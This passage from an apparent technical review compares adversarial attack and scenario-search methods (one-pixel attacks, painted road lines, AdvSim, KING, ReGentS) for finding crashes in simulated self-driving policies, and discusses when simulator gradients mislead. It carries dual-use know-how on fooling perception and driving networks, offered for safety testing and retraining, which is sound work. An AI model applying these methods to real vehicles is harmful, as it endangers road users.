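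In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used differential evolution to search for the position and colour of a single altered pixel. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the initial population has 400 candidates of five numbers each, two for the position and three for the colour. The algorithm creates a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two members of the population to a third. Changing one pixel fooled a classifier on 68.36% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, but on only 16.04% from ImageNet, whose pictures are much larger.

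The one-pixel search has only five parameters, fewer than most scenario searches, so an input attack need not involve thousands of dimensions. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reports that a network vulnerable to ordinary perturbations may resist one-pixel changes, and vice versa. A single pixel is unlikely to matter much for driving, because it would have to keep working from frame to frame in a large camera image.

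The attacks that paint lines on the road also keep the search space small. Boloor and colleagues tried one setting after another, sweeping a line across the lane, rotating it between 0 and 180 degrees and, for a pair of lines, varying the gap. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* used Bayesian optimisation, and also searched for patterns that make the car follow a path the attacker chooses.

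*Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) compares Bayesian optimisation with a gradient-based search on 40 driving scenarios in CARLA. The gradient method uses a differentiable operation to composite the adversarial pattern into camera images, so CARLA itself doesn't have to be differentiable. This method found more effective patterns than Bayesian optimisation and needed far fewer drives. The final tests ran in CARLA, with ten runs per scenario and randomly placed traffic, so the advantage also held outside the composited images.

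### AdvSim and KING

The same approach works for traffic if a simple differentiable model replaces the part of the simulator that has no gradient. KING, which is built this way and takes its search space from AdvSim, provides the most direct comparison of gradients with evolution on driving scenarios.

In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) altered how other road users move and simulated lidar data for the altered scenes. They generated each car's path by feeding a sequence of steering and acceleration commands into a bicycle model, which treats a car as two wheels joined by a rigid bar. This ensures that a car could physically drive the path. They tried several black-box algorithms to find harmful paths, including Bayesian optimisation. Some of the scenarios they found cause no collision but still make planning difficult.

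KING, by Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), keeps these parameters but searches them with gradients. A scenario lasts 20 seconds at four steps per second, and each adversarial car has two controls at each of the 80 steps, which makes 160 parameters for one car and 640 for four. The search starts from ordinary traffic and repeats three steps. It simulates the scenario with the driving policy at the wheel, computes a cost, and adjusts the controls to lower the cost. The main part of the cost is the average distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest adversary,

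$$\min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} d(s_t^{\text{ego}}, s_t^{i})$$

where $s_t^i$ is the state of adversary $i$ at step $t$. Two further terms penalise adversaries for getting too close to one another and for leaving the road.

#### Direct and indirect gradients

An adversary's controls $a$ affect the cost $C$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dC}{da} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^{\text{adv}}}\frac{ds^{\text{adv}}}{da}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^{\text{ego}}}\frac{ds^{\text{ego}}}{da}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

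The gradient's direct path runs through the adversary's own motion. If the adversary brakes, it ends up further back. The indirect path runs through the ego vehicle's reaction. The adversary's braking changes the driving policy's sensor input, so the policy acts differently and the ego vehicle's position changes too. KING omits the indirect path, which requires backpropagation through the sensor simulation and the policy.

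The resulting gradient is wrong whenever the policy reacts. Suppose the adversary is in front of the ego vehicle and brakes 1 m/s² harder, which puts it half a metre closer after one second. If the ego vehicle brakes almost as hard in response, the gap barely changes, but KING still computes the gradient as if the gap had shrunk by the full half metre. KING limits the effect of this error by simulating the scenario again after every update, so the next objective value reflects the policy's actual reaction, although the gradient still omits it.

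#### Results against black-box search

Hanselmann and colleagues tested each method on 80 routes from four CARLA towns, with one, two and four adversaries. The policy was AIM-BEV, an imitation-trained planner that receives an exact map of the road and the other vehicles, so this comparison involves no camera. A search counted as successful if the ego vehicle crashed while the adversaries stayed on the road and did not hit one another. Every method had 180 seconds per route on one graphics card:

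| Method | Success, 1 car | Success, 2 cars | Success, 4 cars | Success overall | Seconds until half the scenarios crash | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING, direct gradient | 86.25% | 82.50% | 78.75% | 82.50% | 7.78 | 1.90 |
| KING, both gradients | 78.75% | 72.50% | 76.25% | 75.83% | 16.14 | 3.27 |
| CMA-ES | 67.50% | 75.00% | 62.50% | 68.33% | 8.17 | 1.40 |
| Random search | 62.50% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 66.67% | 9.66 | 1.38 |
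| Bayesian optimisation | 63.75% | 68.75% | 63.75% | 65.00% | 14.34 | 1.73 |
| SimBA | 60.00% | 71.25% | 61.25% | 64.17% | 15.84 | 1.38 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.50% | 30.00% | 21.25% | 29.58% | Never | 4.43 |

KING's claimed 20% advantage over CMA-ES is relative. KING succeeded in 198 of 240 scenarios and CMA-ES in 164, a difference of 14 percentage points. Computing the gradient made each KING iteration only about a third longer than a CMA-ES iteration.

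CMA-ES did hardly better than random search, which succeeded in 160 scenarios. This is unsurprising given the 640 dimensions it had to search. CMA-ES can complete about 130 iterations in 180 seconds. If each iteration is one simulation, as the similar time for random search suggests, that is too few for even one good gradient estimate, let alone for learning which controls should vary together. The result shows that gradients help when simulations are scarce, but it is little evidence of how CMA-ES would do with a hundred times as many simulations, or with a dozen well-chosen parameters instead of 640.

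SimBA and Bandit-TD began as black-box attacks on image classifiers. Bandit-TD is the closest to the method of Ilyas and colleagues because it estimates gradients from differences between outcomes. It came last by a wide margin, and its success rate fell steadily as the number of cars grew. A method that works well on a classifier, where it can make thousands of fast queries, can still fail on a simulator that allows about 40 iterations.

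Many of the scenarios were easy for every method except Bandit-TD. With one adversary, random search took 9.25 seconds, or about seven iterations, to make the policy crash in half the scenarios, which was slightly faster than KING. KING's advantage is in the harder scenarios and in those with more cars. With four adversaries, it made the policy crash in half the scenarios in 6.40 seconds, compared with 9.39 for CMA-ES and 15.22 for random search.

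#### TransFuser

Because KING ignores the indirect path, it can attack a policy even when the sensor simulation has no gradient. Hanselmann and colleagues ran it against TransFuser, a camera-and-lidar network, using images from CARLA's ordinary renderer. TransFuser crashed in at least 80% of the scenarios with four adversaries, compared with a collision rate below 20% on CARLA's hand-written scenarios.

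A rule-based driver with access to exact object positions was run on the same scenarios to check which crashes were avoidable. For both policies, it found no safe alternative in around 20% of the scenarios. The rest included cut-ins, head-on collisions, merges and collisions at junctions. In one, an adversary stopped inside a junction and TransFuser failed to slow down.

This is good evidence that a camera-based policy has many avoidable failures that KING can find. It doesn't show that gradients beat evolution on such a policy, because the black-box methods were run only against AIM-BEV. The success rates in the table also count crashes that no driver could have avoided.

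#### Fine-tuning on the failures

The rule-based driver's solutions also served as training data. Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 solvable scenarios, held out a fifth of them for testing, and fine-tuned AIM-BEV on different mixtures of data. They tested it on the held-out scenarios and on 82 routes through busy junctions in a town that KING had not used:

| Data for fine-tuning | Collisions, held-out KING scenarios | Collisions, busy junctions | Driving score, busy junctions |
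|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 86.7 |
| Ordinary driving only | 57.1% | 19.5% | 86.9 |
| KING scenarios only | 28.6% | 6.1% | 88.4 |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 90.2 |

The second row is the control that AutoFuzz's retraining experiment lacked. More training on ordinary driving prevented 43% of the held-out crashes but did not make the policy safer at the busy junctions. The adversaries in the held-out crashes follow fixed paths, so a car that drives slightly differently may miss them. Some of the improvement after AutoFuzz's retraining probably has the same cause.

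The KING scenarios still halved the remaining crashes and cut collisions at the busy junctions by more than half. Training on them alone made the policy complete slightly less of its routes, but adding ordinary driving fully made up for this. The experiment tested only a planner with perfect perception, so it doesn't show whether TransFuser would gain as much.

### ReGentS and the side effects of a distance cost

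In *ReGentS*, Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) tried KING on real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with up to 32 road users per scene. They found that KING's gradients often made cars behave oddly. The tested planner, adapted from AIM-BEV, again received exact positions.

The strangest effect was that the adversary swerved left and right, and sometimes hit a third car. If the adversary is 20 metres directly in front of the ego vehicle, pointing 3 degrees to the left, and both are driving at 10 m/s, the search should make it brake. But turning further left also shortens the distance slightly, because the adversary loses forward progress. After one second, a heading of 10 degrees instead of 3 brings it 7 centimetres closer. The steering gradient therefore pushes the adversary to turn away, and the larger angle makes the gradient stronger at the next update. Real data makes the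 swerving worse because recorded headings are never perfectly aligned.

If the adversary starts behind the ego vehicle, the gradient instead lines it up with the ego vehicle and speeds it up until it causes a rear-end collision, which a car in dense traffic usually can't avoid. The cost function can also single out whichever car is nearest at the start, even if that car is parked. Averaging the distance over the whole scenario can pull back a car that only needed to reach a junction at the right moment.

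ReGentS adds three rules. It cancels steering updates for an adversary that spends too many steps ahead of the ego vehicle while pointing away from it. It also excludes stationary cars and cars that spend most of the original scene within a 45-degree sector behind the ego vehicle.

Yin and colleagues started with 200 scenes, and the planner crashed in 25.5% of them before they changed anything. In the 149 scenes without an original crash, KING produced a collision in 73 (48.99%) and ReGentS in 90 (60.40%). Removing candidates thus increased the number of collisions, probably because the search no longer wasted effort on poor ones.

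KING's drop from about 80% in CARLA to 49% is harder to interpret because the traffic, the planner and the simulator all changed. Yin and colleagues also computed the gradient exactly instead of using KING's approximation. They didn't have another driver attempt the scenarios, so nobody knows how many of the extra collisions are avoidable. The examples do show that a physically possible path can still be implausible, and that following the gradient closely can make a flawed cost function more harmful.

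### When gradients through a simulator mislead

Even an exact gradient can point in the wrong direction. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to estimate the gradient of a smoothed objective. The first-order estimate differentiates the simulator at each randomly perturbed variant and averages the resulting gradients. The zeroth-order estimate uses only outcomes, as an evolution strategy does. For smooth systems, both estimates are correct on average, and the first-order one is usually less noisy.

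The first-order and zeroth-order estimates differ when the outcome jumps at a threshold. In the crash example, the simulator's slope is zero for every variant on both sides of the threshold, so the first-order estimate is always zero, although the correct answer at $\sigma = 1$ is 0.24. Its variance is also zero, so an engineer who checked only how well the samples agreed would consider it perfectly reliable. The zeroth-order estimate is noisy but correct on average. Most terms of the PDMS jump in this way.

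Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the first-order estimate correct on average but not much more useful. Suppose the outcome rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 1 to 1.01. The ramp's slope is 100, and each variant has about a 0.24% chance of landing on it. In 79% of batches of 100 simulations, no variant lands on the ramp and the estimate is zero. If exactly one does, the estimate is 1, about four times too large. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias because a typical sample looks consistent but is wrong.

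Stiffness and chaos also make first-order estimates noisy. In a stiff system, small changes produce large forces. In a block-pushing task, first-order gradients did better when the simulator modelled contact as a soft spring, and zeroth-order gradients did better when the spring was a hundred times stiffer. Chaos adds noise over long simulations because the slopes from each step multiply. In a double pendulum, their product eventually became noisier than the zeroth-order estimate.

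The zeroth-order estimate has its own limit. Suh and colleagues show that its variance is at most

$$\frac{B_V^2 B_\pi^2}{N}\cdot\frac{Hn}{\sigma^2}$$

for $N$ simulations of $H$ steps with $n$ noisy controls at each step, where $B_V$ limits the total cost and $B_\pi$ how strongly the controls depend on the parameters. The bound doesn't depend on how steep the simulator is, but it does grow with $Hn$. For four adversaries with two controls each over 80 steps, $Hn$ is 8 × 80, the same 640 as before.

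KING avoids the worst of these problems because it measures distance instead of counting crashes and ends the simulation at the first contact, so its gradient never passes through the physics of a collision. Dropping the indirect path also removes the long chain of derivatives through the policy's repeated reactions. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute the weaker result with both gradients to the extra computing time, but noise from this chain could have contributed. Running both versions for the same number of iterations would help separate the two explanations.

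#### Combining the two estimates

An optimiser can also mix the first-order estimate $\hat g_1$ with the zeroth-order estimate $\hat g_0$:

$$\hat g = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_0]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_0] + \mathrm{Var}[\hat g_1]}$$

This gives more weight to the less noisy estimate. It fails in the crash example because $\hat g_1$ has no variance, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the mixture is zero. Suh and colleagues therefore reduce $\alpha$ when the two estimates disagree too much. Their method solved a simulated tennis task in which the first-order gradient alone produced a player that missed many balls.

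In 2026 Onoda, Parmas and colleagues revisited this work in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* They found that the safeguard needs many simulations and must be tuned for each task. They propose a simpler test, which relies on a property of smooth functions: if the outcomes vary widely, the slopes must either vary too or have an average clearly different from zero. The slopes in the crash example do neither. At $\sigma = 1$ the outcomes have a variance of 0.13, so the test requires the slopes to have a variance of at least 0.19, before allowing for sampling error. The slopes have zero variance, so the optimiser switches to the zeroth-order estimate.

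On standard robotics tasks, however, Onoda and colleagues got strong results without testing for jumps. They weighted the two estimates separately at each time step according to their variance, and concluded that noise is often a bigger practical problem than bias from jumps. Both papers concern robots and simple mechanical systems. Traffic may behave differently, because a policy that switches abruptly to braking can create a jump even when nothing collides.

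### The methods compared

The costs in the table come from different tasks and hardware, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | Access to the tested network | Search space | Cost | Plausibility limits | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic scenario search, as in AutoFuzz | Behaviour only | A few dozen numbers and categories | Hundreds of simulations of about 40 seconds | Ranges and constraints set by the user | Collisions and lane departures from particular combinations of traffic and timing |
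| CMA-ES on other cars' controls | Behaviour only | 160 to 640 numbers | 1.40 seconds per iteration; close to random search after 180 seconds | Bicycle model, penalties for leaving the road and for collisions between adversaries | Collisions, in fewer scenarios than KING |
| KING | Behaviour only, with the direct gradient | 160 to 640 numbers | 1.90 seconds per iteration | Same as for CMA-ES; ramming and swerving remain possible | Cut-ins, head-on and junction collisions, some unavoidable |
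| Estimated-gradient image attack, as by Ilyas and colleagues | Outputs only | Every pixel | 11,550 queries per image (median) | Small change per pixel | Wrong labels on single images |
| One-pixel attack | Output probabilities only | Five numbers | A population of 400 candidates, tested over several generations | One pixel, of any colour | Weak spots that ordinary perturbations may miss |
| White-box perturbation attack | Weights and gradients | Every pixel | One forward and one backward pass per step | Small change per pixel | Steering and path errors, which lead to a crash only if they persist |
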